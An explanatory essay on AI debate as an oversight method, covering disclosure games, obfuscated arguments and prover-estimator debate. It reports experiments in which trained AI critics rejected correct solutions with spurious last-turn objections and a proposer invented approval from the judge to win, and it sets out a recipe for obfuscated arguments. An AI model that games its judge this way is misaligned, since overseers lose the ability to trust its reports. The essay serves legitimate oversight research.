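How far an objection should move the judge depends on how much more often the critic would raise it against a wrong answer than against a right one. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Take the odds that the change is safe, which are the probability that it is safe divided by the probability that it is not. When the critic objects, the judge should update them as follows:

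odds after = odds before × P(objection | safe) / P(objection | unsafe).

Here P(objection | safe) is the probability that the critic would raise this objection if the change were safe. The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose the team ships a change only if the judge ends up at least 70% sure that it is safe. This threshold should depend on how bad each kind of mistake is.

A judge who starts out 80% sure that a change is safe puts the odds at 4 to 1. From experience with honest reviewers, the judge thinks this objection is three times as likely when a change is unsafe, perhaps because reviewers raise it against 60% of unsafe changes and 20% of safe ones. The objection lowers the odds to 4 to 3, so the judge's belief falls to 4/7, or about 57%, and the change does not ship. A much weaker objection could also have blocked the change, because from a starting belief of 80%, the judge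 only has to consider the objection more than about 1.7 times as likely for an unsafe change.

However, this critic objects to everything. It was certain to raise the same objection whether or not the change was safe, so the likelihood ratio is 1, the judge should stay at 0.8, and the change should ship. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a signal neutral if it is equally likely in every state of the world, and shows that such a signal leaves every starting belief unchanged. The judge who ended up at 0.57 did the arithmetic correctly but applied figures for honest reviewers to a critic that wasn't honest.

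The critic can also win without offering any evidence that the change is unsafe. This time the judge starts only 60% sure that the change is safe, which is odds of 3 to 2, and the proposer presents a proof that the lock holds. The judge thinks proposers could write a proof this convincing for 90% of safe changes but 18% of unsafe ones. The likelihood ratio is 5, so the odds rise to 7.5 to 1 and the judge becomes 88% sure.

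The critic replies that the proof assumes the clocks on all the servers agree, and that a proposer could easily write such a proof for an unsafe change. If the judge now thinks proposers could do so for 64% of unsafe changes, the likelihood ratio drops to about 1.4. The judge's belief ends up at 0.68, which is higher than before the debate but two percentage points below the threshold, so the change does not ship.

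Attacking a proof can at most return the judge to their starting confidence that the change is safe. If that was 0.6, which is below the threshold for shipping, this is enough for the critic to win. If it was 0.8, the change ships even if the critic refutes the proof, so the critic needs a positive reason to think the change is unsafe. A higher threshold therefore lets the critic win more often by attacking the proof alone.

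Whether the judge was right to lower the ratio to 1.4 depends on what the critic contributed. If the critic would say "a proposer could have written this anyway" about any proof, the judge has learned nothing and should have allowed for that possibility when setting the ratio at 5. If the judge had not noticed the assumption about the clocks, the critic has pointed out a real weakness. The formula assumes the judge already knows how strongly each proof supports its conclusion, but a judge who needs a debate often won't know this.

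### Ignoring predictable objections

If a judge learns to ignore objections that the critic would make whether or not the answer is correct, manufactured doubt no longer blocks correct answers, but wrong ones get through too. Suppose 80 of 100 changes are safe and the critic raises the expiring lock against every one. A judge who accepts the objection blocks all 100, including the 80 safe ones, while a judge who ignores it ships all 100, including the 20 unsafe ones.

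But the 20 unsafe changes ship too. Perhaps in five of them the lock really does expire early. The critic said so each time, but it used the same words about the safe changes, so the judge could not pick those five out. By ignoring the objections, the judge reaches the same verdicts as it would without a debate. The critic no longer gains from raising doubt, but its valid objections no longer stop unsafe changes from shipping.

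The wise judge also needs to know whether this critic objects to 20% of safe changes or to all of them. The designer could measure this and give the judge the figure, but the critic keeps changing during training, so an old figure could mislead the judge.

A more careful judge would consider the content of the objection rather than the fact that the critic objected, because the critic would have objected to anything but might not always have had this particular objection to make. This preserves much of the value of a debate and gives the critic a reason to look for evidence that it could find only if the bug were real. It works less well when no such evidence is available in time. If nobody can reproduce a busy day's traffic before the debate ends, an honest critic can offer only the unsupported objection that the judge has learned to ignore.

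The same reasoning applies to the proposer. A trained proposer may learn to write a convincing proof for any change, safe or not, in which case the likelihood ratio of its proofs is also 1. A wise judge who starts out 60% sure stays 60% sure, so the default decides the case before the critic speaks.

### When silence should count against a debater

So far the judge has drawn conclusions only from what the debaters say. Economists have studied what a listener can infer from what an interested party leaves out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and can say anything true about the number, but cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards and hold the seller to the claim.

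If the seller says "at least six", a rational buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven could have said "at least seven" and charged more. A seller who says nothing must have an empty box, since even one apple would have been worth mentioning. Buyers therefore assume the worst that is consistent with what they have heard, so every seller with something in the box does best to reveal the exact number, a result economists call unravelling.

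Milgrom reached a similar result in what he called a persuasion game. He thought the game could also describe regulatory decisions and courtroom battles. A salesman holds several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each one, but cannot misreport any. If reporting is free and the buyer can detect when data are missing, the buyer does best to adopt "extreme skepticism" and assume that the salesman concealed the missing data because they were very unfavourable. The salesman then does best to disclose everything.

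This gives a judge a way to counter manufactured doubt. Suppose the judge knows that the critic has tested the lock under heavy load, and that the test would have exposed any bug. A critic who had seen a customer charged twice would have shown the judge that result. So if the critic says only that the lock may expire, the judge can conclude that the test found no bug, and the vague objection becomes good evidence that the change is safe. The same inference works against a proposer who has run the test but does not mention the result.

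The result depends on several conditions. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) points out that Grossman and Milgrom assume the informed party always wants to push the listener's belief in the same direction. A critic who is rewarded when the judge rejects the answer fits this assumption. The listener must also know that the party has the information. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, but debates often fail to meet this condition.

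Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers sometimes withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, even though releasing it would not reduce the company's future earnings. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises the case he studied, in which a manager may have no evidence and cannot prove that. Someone with bad evidence can then pretend to have none. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) explains that low-type senders can stay silent and pass for high types who have no evidence to show.

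The judge in the earlier example is 80% sure that the change is safe. Suppose there is an even chance that the critic managed to run the test, and that the critic shows the result if the change failed and objects vaguely otherwise. Of 100 changes, the critic exposes 10 of the 20 unsafe ones. The judge hears only a vague objection to the other 80 safe and 10 unsafe changes, so the judge's belief that such a change is safe should rise to 80/90, or 0.89. It would have risen to 1 if the judge had known that the critic always ran the test. Ten unsafe changes get through because the judge doesn't know what the critic knows, but a vague objection still counts in the proposer's favour.

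Uncertainty can also hurt an honest proposer. Let *h* be the probability that the proposer ran the test, and assume that it would show a good result and hide a bad one. If it shows nothing, the probability that the change is safe is

0.8(1 − *h*) / (0.8(1 − *h*) + 0.2).

If the judge thinks there is a 10% chance that the proposer ran the test, the proposer's silence lowers the judge's belief only slightly, from 0.8 to 0.78. If the judge puts that chance at 50%, the belief falls to 0.67, and at 90% it falls to 0.29. With the 0.7 threshold, the judge rejects the change when the proposer is silent if it thinks the chance is above about 42%. A proposer that never had time to run the test suffers as much as one that is hiding a failure, because it cannot prove that it has nothing to hide.

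The designer can reduce this problem by recording every test the debaters run and showing the record to the judge. A cigarette company could fund studies in private, but an AI debater usually works on computers the designer controls. The record would still miss anything a critic worked out by reasoning alone, such as that the lock is sound.

The judge must also be able to understand and check what the debaters disclose. Grossman deliberately left out information that is hard to communicate. His example is a doctor who could explain a contribution to the study of ulcers only by giving the patient about four years of medical school. The doctor could instead say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", but nobody could easily verify that. A judge who is weaker than the debaters is often in the patient's position, so the judge should not read much into a debater's failure to present a proof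 that the judge could not have followed. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, likewise finds that the unravelling argument "has no force" for an arbitrator between two parties when what they know is not verifiable.

Even when all the conditions hold, people are less suspicious of silence than they should be. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* describes a laboratory game in which Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the prediction. Players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not, and how much they withheld depended closely on their beliefs about the receivers. As the headline suggests, receivers tended to overestimate quality when they heard nothing. A human judge may therefore need to be told explicitly to ask what each debater could have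 shown but did not.

### Claims that rest on many facts

In Kovařík and Carey's model, a critic can mislead the judge using only true statements. Both debaters know every fact about the world, and neither lies, because the opponent could point out a lie and the judge could check it. Each debater has *N* turns. If the answer depends on at most *N* facts, the honest side can reveal them all without help, and the judge reaches the right answer. If it depends on *N* + 1 facts, the judge's error can be as large as possible.

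The worst cases are claims that need every one of their supporting facts, like the payment change with its ten components, where the critic only has to avoid helping. If such a claim rests on *K* facts, the proposer has shown *m* of them, and each of the others is true with probability *q*, then the judge's belief is

*q*^(*K* − *m*).

That example gave each component even odds of being sound. Better odds help less as the number of components grows. If each component of the payment system is 95% likely to be sound, a change that depends on ten components starts at a probability of 0.6 and passes the threshold after the proposer has shown that four are sound. A change that depends on 100 components starts at 0.006, and the proposer has to show that 94 are sound.

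Kovařík and Carey's judge makes this unfairness worse by ignoring that the debaters choose what to reveal. In their model, the critic knows which components are faulty and would win outright by naming one. If the critic had many turns and never did so, a judge who reasoned like Grossman's buyers would conclude that no component is faulty. The proposer could then win without demonstrating anything. So the unfairness depends partly on a naive judge, but it remains even with a more sophisticated one if the critic might not know which components are faulty. That is usually the case in real software, where a critic may have no more idea than the proposer whether the lock will hold on a busy day.

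Some questions leave the judge at even odds until the proposer has revealed every fact. One example, from Kovařík and Carey, is whether the number of true facts in a list is odd, since a single unknown fact could change the answer. The critic would win half of these debates if ties were broken at random, but all of them if the default favoured it.

A short debate can also mislead the judge when the arguments are independent and none is decisive. In this version, each debater uses its strongest arguments first, and the judge multiplies the odds by each argument's likelihood ratio. For example, the proposer might have 40 small pieces of evidence that each multiply the odds by 1.2, while the critic has only three, each of which halves them. A judge who started at even odds and heard everything would reach odds of about 184 to 1 in favour of the change. After three turns each, however, the judge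 would think there was only an 18% chance that the change is safe. The proposer would need 17 turns to pass the 0.7 threshold, even though the critic would run out of useful arguments after three.

The critic can also stall by revealing a problem that takes the proposer one or more turns to fix. Kovařík and Carey assume that both the problem and its fix are unlikely, so the judge almost gives up on the change until the proposer reveals the fix.

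In the payment system, the critic might point out that one server's clock runs fast. The proposer then needs two turns to show that the lock allows for this and that the allowance is large enough. Suppose the proposer has ten turns and needs four for its own case. The remaining six are enough to answer three such objections. If the critic raises a fourth, the judge is left with an unanswered problem when the debate ends, even though the change is safe. Even a judge who understands the critic's motives has reason to wait for the answer, because the problem is real and such problems usually have no fix.

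An unanswerable objection works best in the last turn, when a debater can make much bolder claims because the opponent can't reply. Kovařík and Carey propose testing for this effect by running the same debate again with the speaking order reversed. If the result changes a lot, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. But a critic with enough objections to fill every turn could pass this test, because the proposer would run out of time in either order.

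Stalling gains much less when no single fact can overturn the answer. Kovařík and Carey prove this for a version in which each argument reveals part of a fact and each fact in the list matters at most half as much as the one before. If the answer can vary by at most 1 in total, the judge's error after *N* rounds is at most 1/2^⌊√*N*⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. This limit is 1/8 after 9 rounds and 1/32 after 25. An estimate of how much a change will slow the shop down might behave like this, because each further cause of delay adds less than the last. The claim "No customer will be charged twice" does not, because a single fact can overturn it.

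Kovařík and Carey also consider allowing a second debate about whether one debater is arguing unfairly, but they warn that this may be harder to judge than the original question. Part of the difficulty is that delay is sometimes honest. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate limited to 100 moves about a game that may last longer. A debater can claim that the game will go on too long to settle, and support this by holding out for 100 moves while the opponent tries to win quickly. The opponent can disprove the claim by winning within that limit.

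A debater who holds out shows that the question cannot be settled within the limit, which is useful to know, but not that the opponent's answer is wrong. A "do not ship" rule treats an unsettled question the same as a wrong answer. Irving and colleagues proposed rewarding justified claims of ignorance, but it is hard to check whether such a reward works as intended. A designer would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance too often, but might not notice when a debater gave a confident answer and should have admitted ignorance, if the opponent could not win by pointing this out.

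## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

A critic may have good reason to think an argument is wrong without being able to say where. In the payment dispute, the critic might have seen hundreds of similar systems and recognise this one as the kind that fails. The prime-counting game avoided this difficulty by assuming that the opponent could always name the half of the range with the false count, but real debaters often can't because their computing power is limited.

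In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates they had run between people on physics problems. They had repeatedly changed the rules to stop debaters from winning through evasion, ambiguity or misleading implications, but they had no fix for obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build an argument so large that neither side could find the fatal error in it.

### How to build one

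RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two secret primes. RSA encryption relies on such numbers being infeasible to factor, but a quick test can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. An honest debater can therefore run the test, prove that it is reliable, and conclude that RSA-2048 is not prime.

The dishonest debater says that it is prime. If it were not, it would have a prime factor no larger than its square root. In a slightly tidied version of Barnes and Christiano's example, the dishonest debater picks some number *X* below the square root and makes two claims:

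1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor up to *X*.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor between *X* and its square root.

The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but not which one. If it could always identify the false claim, it could find the factor by halving the range about a thousand times, which would break the encryption. The dishonest debater can keep splitting each claim in two. After ten rounds, only one of the 1,024 claims is false, so a judge who checks one at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding it.

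Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for such arguments. The debater starts from the answer it has to defend and looks for a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if the answer is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. The debater then asserts the claim, asserts that the answer follows from it, and repeats the procedure. Eventually it either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to argue for almost anything.

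Their version in formal logic shows why the error is so hard to find. To defend a false statement *F*, the debater picks a statement *A* that has even odds of being true, and asserts

*A*, and *A* ⇒ *F*,

where the arrow means "implies". Because *F* is false, exactly one of these is false: the first if *A* is false, and the second if *A* is true. To defend either assertion, which we can call *S*, the debater picks a new statement *B* with even odds and asserts

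*B* ⇒ *S*, and (*B* ⇒ *S*) ⇒ *S*.

If *S* is true, both of these assertions are true. If *S* is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on *B*. After *k* rounds there are 2^*k* assertions. If *S* is false, only one of them is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

### The same reply to good and bad arguments

Suppose a proposer defends an unsafe payment change with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. The critic's honest reply is "There is a flaw somewhere, but I cannot say where." If every step were right, a dishonest critic could say the same thing. In the RSA example, the dishonest debater can make this claim about the proof that the test is reliable.

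The judge could check some steps, but this helps very little. If the judge checks *m* of the 1,000 steps and finds no error, the odds that the argument is sound go up by a factor of only

1 / (1 − *m*/1000).

A judge who starts at even odds and finds no error in 100 steps is only 53% sure. To reach the 70% threshold from the earlier examples, the judge would have to check 572 steps, which would leave little point in having a debate.

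Changing which side wins by default does not help the judge tell a sound argument from one with a hidden flaw. If an argument stands until someone refutes it, obfuscated arguments win, and training rewards proposers for obfuscating whenever they have a wrong answer to defend. Rejecting arguments until someone verifies them lets critics defeat sound ones with vague doubt, and training then rewards critics for claiming that every argument has a hidden flaw.

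The judge can sometimes resolve this by asking whether a debater would have found a flaw if there were one, much as Grossman's buyers drew conclusions from a seller's silence. An honest debater could explain that the proof about the primality test is easy to check, while factoring is hard. Failing to find an error in the proof is then evidence that it has none, but failing to find a factor is almost no evidence that none exists. For this reason, Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example itself would defeat a debate.

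They think other cases are harder, because the honest debater may not know whether its opponent would have found the flaw, or may know it only from experience that it cannot pass on. One reader suggested a further debate about whether an argument looks obfuscated. The reply was that an expert might be able to say only that, after many physics problems, one approach feels messy and another feels clean. A judge without that experience cannot check this.

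### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano recruited judges who passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate problems would be hard for them. The problems involved things like icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, every problem they had been studying allowed an obfuscated argument that looked like an honest one. They published several of these arguments as trees, in which each claim branches into the claims that support it. There seemed to be no easy way to find the error in an argument without reading every claim.

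The honest arguments were also long, and an error in any of their many claims could undermine them. Two honest argument trees had about 30 claims each when less than half complete. At the ends of the branches, the debaters barely disagreed, and the largest gap was between about 100% and 96%. To favour the honest side there, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

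A figure like 99% could come from the debate rules, which scored debaters on the probabilities they gave. Under a logarithmic score, an honest debater who says 99.9% would score higher than a dishonest one who says 96% only if the judge is at least 98.9% sure of the claim.

Small differences in confidence matter because the probabilities of the claims multiply. If 30 independent claims must all hold, and the judge is 99% sure of each, the whole argument has a 74% chance of being right. At 98% the chance is 55%, and at 96% it is 29%. With a 70% threshold, a critic could block a sound change by lowering the judge's confidence in each claim from 99% to 98%, and few people can tell those two levels apart.

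These debates are better evidence that the tactic exists than that it usually works. Barnes and Christiano published examples instead of win rates, and nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the hidden errors. Barnes and Christiano were less sure that obfuscation added much in free-form debates, because a dishonest debater already had plenty of other ways to confuse the judge.

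Still, the result undercut a large part of the original hope for debate. The theorem that a limited judge could check anything in PSPACE assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. If the debaters are limited too, Barnes and Christiano argue, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify. They also think experts are often justified in being 90% confident of a claim even when they couldn't write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Buhl and colleagues accordingly list a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things a safety case based on debate still needs.

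### Checking whether a debater could find the flaw

The simplest remedy is to forbid large arguments that nobody has written out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes a protocol in which one debater writes down every step in a form that people can judge, the other points to a step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The opponent can find any error by reading the whole argument. For the payment change, the first debater would have to explain every line of code in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance, which may be far more work than writing the code.

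The same post explores a way to test a debater's claim to know something. Suppose the dishonest debater says it knows there is no factor in a certain interval. The opponent multiplies two primes it chose itself and asks a fresh copy of that debater the same kind of question about the product. Because the opponent made the problem, it knows the right answer and can catch the copy if it bluffs.

A similar test could expose a critic that objects to everything. The proposer could plant a known bug in some code and see whether the critic finds it. If the critic reliably finds planted bugs, its failure to find one in the real change is some evidence that the change has none.

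For some problems, a debater cannot make realistic practice cases with known answers. The post gives a counterexample based on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the output. In a proof-of-work puzzle, the solver gets one string and must find a second so that hashing the two together gives a rare kind of result, such as one that begins with many zeros. A debater cannot easily prepare such a puzzle with a known solution, because finding even one pair of strings that works is hard. In the comments on the post, one of the researchers said they did not know how to make this protocol work in general, but that a different one with better properties was coming.

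### Prover-estimator debate

That protocol appeared in 2025. The current version is by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, and it corrects an error in the main theorem of the first. The prover takes the proposer's role and the estimator takes the critic's, but the estimator never has to locate a flaw. It only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. The debate works as follows:

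1. The prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives the probability that it is.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too low, too high or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including any ways in which they depend on each other.
4. The protocol calculates how likely the main claim would be if those probabilities were right, and compares the result with the estimator's earlier answer.
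5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the debate repeats from step 2. Eventually a subclaim is simple enough for a person to judge, and the protocol compares the estimator's probability with that person's verdict.

Each comparison pays the prover, on average,

*stake* × *direction* × (*new probability* − *old probability*).

The direction is 1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". The prover therefore gains if it correctly predicted which way the estimator was wrong. In the last comparison, the new probability is the human verdict, which counts as 1 or 0. The prover also receives a small reward at the start, proportional to the probability the estimator gave to the prover's answer. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

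The stakes rise by a factor of *ρ* each round, where *ρ* describes how fragile an argument the protocol allows. An argument is *ρ*-stable if errors of at most *ε* in the probabilities of the subclaims can change the probability of the main claim by at most *ρε*. Li and colleagues use the same quantity to measure sensitivity, so when a claim needs all of its parts, *ρ* equals the number of parts.

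Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for each side. If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable, it can secure an average reward of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) against any estimator, however powerful. Here *d* is the number of times the debate divides a claim. For every prover strategy, there is also an estimator with comparable computing power that limits the prover's average reward to about 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover that lies more often therefore gets a lower average reward, even if its arguments are obfuscated.

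The second guarantee works because the estimator only needs probabilities that the prover cannot distinguish from the truth. Suppose an argument has ten parts, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator can give the main claim a 0% chance of being true and each part a 90% chance. If the prover then picks a part and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so its average gain is zero.

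These results apply on average over many questions, so the rewards on any one question may favour the wrong side. They also assume that the estimator has access to the same knowledge as the prover. In the comments below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving said that this might not hold if the prover were a stronger or very different model, which could then make arguments that the estimator cannot defend against.

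### Whether vague doubt still pays the estimator

An estimator cannot profit from vague doubt if the argument is stable. Suppose the team accepts that the lock holds if at least six of ten independent tests support that claim, and all ten do. Five results would have to be wrong to overturn it, so *ρ* is 2. If the claim is split into subclaims once, the stakes are 1/4 for the opening payment, 1/2 for the comparison between the tests and the main claim, and 1 for the human check.

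A dishonest estimator says the claim has only a 20% chance of being true. If it rates the tests honestly, the protocol detects that ten good tests are inconsistent with 20%. To stay consistent, the estimator has to rate at least one good test at 60% or lower, and the prover can pick that test for the human check. Either way, the prover gains 0.2 from the estimator's dishonesty, as the first three rows of the table show.

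| Estimator's behaviour | Opening payment | Comparison | Human check | Prover's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates everything honestly at 100% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Rates the claim at 20% but the tests at 100% | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Rates the claim at 20% and each test at 60% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Rates the claim at 20% and each test at 92%, when all ten tests must hold | 0.05 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

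The last row uses the same stakes for a claim that needs all ten tests. The estimator can now spread its doubt across them. It gives an 80% chance that exactly one test is wrong, equally likely to be any of the ten, so each test gets 92%. These estimates are consistent with a 20% chance that the whole claim is true, and the human check exposes an error of only eight percentage points. The prover ends up with 0.13 instead of 0.25, although everything it said was true.

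If the estimator goes further and rates the claim at 0% and each test at 90%, the honest prover gets only 0.10. The same ratings were correct for the obfuscated argument with one false part. They express "there is a flaw somewhere, but I cannot say where" in numbers, and for a fragile argument they are almost as hard to refute as the words. With 100 tests, the estimator would only need to rate each at 99%, and the prover would get 0.01.

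The designer could instead raise the stakes faster, by setting *ρ* to 10 for a claim with ten necessary parts. The estimator would then lose more from doubt than it gained. But the guaranteed reward for an honest prover would shrink. If the debate divides claims three times, the guarantee is 1/16 when *ρ* is 2 and 1/10,000 when *ρ* is 10. The designer would have to run about 1,000 debates instead of about 8 to get a useful training signal, which is no better than checking all 1,000 claims at the bottom of the tree.

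So the protocol still has a default. If neither debater can find an error in the estimator's probabilities, the estimator wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this errs on the side of safety, because the protocol cannot distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are unstable. A false argument fails whether it is stable or not, but a true one may also fail if the prover cannot find a stable version.

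Barnes objected in the comments on the 2025 post that the protocol does not solve the examples in which she and Christiano had found the problem. She had always thought the difficulty was accepting honest arguments that resemble obfuscated ones, since a judge can easily avoid being fooled by rejecting anything that might be obfuscated. She added that the stability condition rules out any proof in which every step has to be correct. Irving agreed with her broader assessment and said that later experiments on debate had been too weak to detect the problem.

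This problem matters more if people often need fragile arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it is natural to distrust an argument that combines many imprecise human judgements and fails if any one of them is wrong. That distrust is reasonable when asking whether a drug works, where many studies can support the same conclusion. It is less helpful for a claim such as "No customer will be charged twice." Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a prover could offer overlapping software tests, so that no single test decides the matter, and that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Neither remedy helps with a rare traffic pattern that nobody can reproduce or describe precisely.

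### Later theory

The protocol by Li and colleagues lets the critic object that an argument is too sensitive, and it strengthens the guarantees for the same class of arguments. An honest prover with a sufficiently stable argument always wins, so the critic cannot win just by claiming that there is a hidden flaw. Both sides do best by being honest on each question.

The critic picks a subclaim to examine at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters to the conclusion, so it does not need to know which subclaim is wrong. If the prover's answer is false, each run of the debate catches it with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. With three levels of subclaims (*d* = 3), that is 1/8 when *ρ* is 2, so 23 runs are enough to catch a false answer with 95% probability. When *ρ* is 10, about 3,000 runs are needed.

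Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgement only by asking questions and reading the answers can do substantially better. Better debate rules alone are therefore not enough to handle long, fragile arguments. A designer would also need some further assumption about the problem or about how people judge it. Barnes suggested looking for a protocol that can detect when the debaters understand an argument well enough to find any flaw in it.

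Other recent theory does not remove this barrier. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show in *Debate is efficient with your time* that a judge may need to read very little of a debate. If one debater writes out a computation with about a million steps and the other points to an error, the judge has to read only 23 bits. But their model assumes all-powerful debaters, so the opponent can always find the error.

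*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead uses a single prover with no opponent, so there is no critic with an incentive to raise doubts. According to Li and colleagues, however, the method works only if the computation can tolerate errors in a small fraction of the human answers or if those answers have a special algebraic structure. The first condition is a special case of low sensitivity, so it excludes the same kind of fragile argument.

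### An attempt to train a prover and an estimator

There is a proof that a good estimator exists for prover-estimator debate, but not that training will find it. The proof constructs the estimator with a procedure that nobody could run, because each step needs the true answers. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train both debaters with ordinary methods.

Guan and Hou used questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading tests on passages often several thousand words long. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small language model with about a billion parameters. Larger commercial models judged each debate when it ended, in place of a human. Guan and Hou trained for up to 100 rounds, updating the estimator in every round and the prover in every fifth. They also tried versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters.

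None of the models learned steadily. The 1B estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the errors in its probabilities kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed during training. The larger models did no better, although the 8B model trained for four days.

Guan and Hou printed one debate from the 3B model. The prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level, even though it could see the passage. The experiment gives no reason to think the estimator had learned to express doubt because doubt was rewarded, since Guan and Hou trained it to match its probabilities to the judge's answers and did not reward it for the prover's losses. A model that cannot tell whether a claim is true does reasonably well under this training by giving 0.5.

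Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, because the rewards that make honesty the best strategy in theory do not produce it in practice. Their results are too weak to establish that. The models were tiny by the standards of 2026, and the subclaims were often incoherent. The prover had at most about 20 updates in the main experiment, so it barely changed and cannot show much about how its incentives would have shaped it with more training.

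The experiment did not test obfuscation either. Guan and Hou kept the debates shallow to save computing power, built no arguments with hidden flaws, and did not measure whether the debaters produced any. They recommend testing for obfuscation once the training works, using deep arguments, planted errors and some branches that are much harder to check than others.

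## What AI critics learned when trained to win

Two other experiments from 2026 used larger models, and their critics clearly learned from their rewards, unlike the debaters that Guan and Hou trained. In both experiments, a proposer solved competition mathematics problems, and a critic earned reward only by turning the judge against the proposer. By the end of training, both critics attacked almost every solution, including the correct ones. How well these attacks worked depended a great deal on the judge.

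### A critic that called correct solutions incomplete

Kenton and colleagues discuss the first experiment as concurrent work by another team. Both debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard collection of competition questions. In the longer debates, the proposer gave a solution, the critic attacked it, the proposer replied, and the critic responded. The shorter debates ended after the first attack, so the critic spoke last in both forms.

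For comparison, the team trained two proposers without a critic. They rewarded one for matching the true answer, which should give about the best result debate could achieve, and the other for convincing the judge. All the proposers became more accurate. With the small judge, the proposers trained through debate did better than the one rewarded for convincing the judge and worse than the one rewarded for matching the true answer, as the team had expected.

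Meanwhile the judge's verdicts got much worse. After about 50 training steps of the longer debate, the judge was rejecting more and more correct solutions. The team read transcripts and found that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, usually as incomplete or short of a full proof. It had also learned to agree at first that a solution looked correct, then denounce it in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

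A stronger judge, Qwen3-30B, slowed this but did not stop it. Its verdicts were almost perfect at the start, but it too rejected more correct solutions as training went on.

The team blamed two features of the debate: the critic always gained by persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, with no incentive to be honest, and it spoke last. They suggested heavily penalizing any critique that the proposer could expose as spurious, or having both debaters write their final statements at the same time. They were unsure whether these changes would make the debate robust or each would just lead to a subtler failure.

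The published curves come from a single random seed, with one training run of each kind, and results can vary a lot between runs. The team had also spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for the proposer with no critic. The team limited each response to 768 tokens, or roughly 500 to 600 words, and the limit also applied to the private reasoning. Kenton and colleagues think the team set this limit because the problems were otherwise too easy for Qwen3-30B. With so little room, a critic may have found it easier to bluff than to look for a real error.

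The proposer kept improving even though the judge rejected so many correct solutions, because the training method compared eight attempts at the same problem and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If half the attempts are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, the average reward is 0.6, and correct solutions earn 0.3 more than that on average. If a harsh critic cuts the acceptance rates to 20% and 5%, the average reward drops to 0.125, but correct solutions still earn 0.075 more than that on average.

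Training therefore still pushes the proposer towards correct solutions, but more weakly. With these figures, an equally clear signal would require about 11 times as many debates. If the critic could make the judge reject everything, every solution would score the same and the proposer would learn nothing.

### The DeepMind experiment

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues published their larger experiment, with harder problems and more capable models. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary school students. The debaters were copies of a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. The proposer was slightly worse at them than the judge at the start of training but soon overtook it. In the main version, each debater wrote only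 once before the judge voted.

In the comparison without a critic, the proposer learned to fill its solutions with made-up approval from the judge and a nonexistent critic, the kind of behavior debate was meant to prevent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such approval. In one transcript, the judge accepted a wrong answer to a puzzle about a secretary's pile of letters after the proposer reported that the critic could find no flaws and added "Easy win".

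Debate did better on accuracy:

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Proposer alone, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% |
| Proposer and critic, rewarded by the judge | 74.7% |
| Proposer alone, rewarded for true answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on true answers. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak with debate, whereas it declined after peaking in the training without a critic. Someone training a model on questions without known answers couldn't measure its accuracy, so they wouldn't know when to stop.

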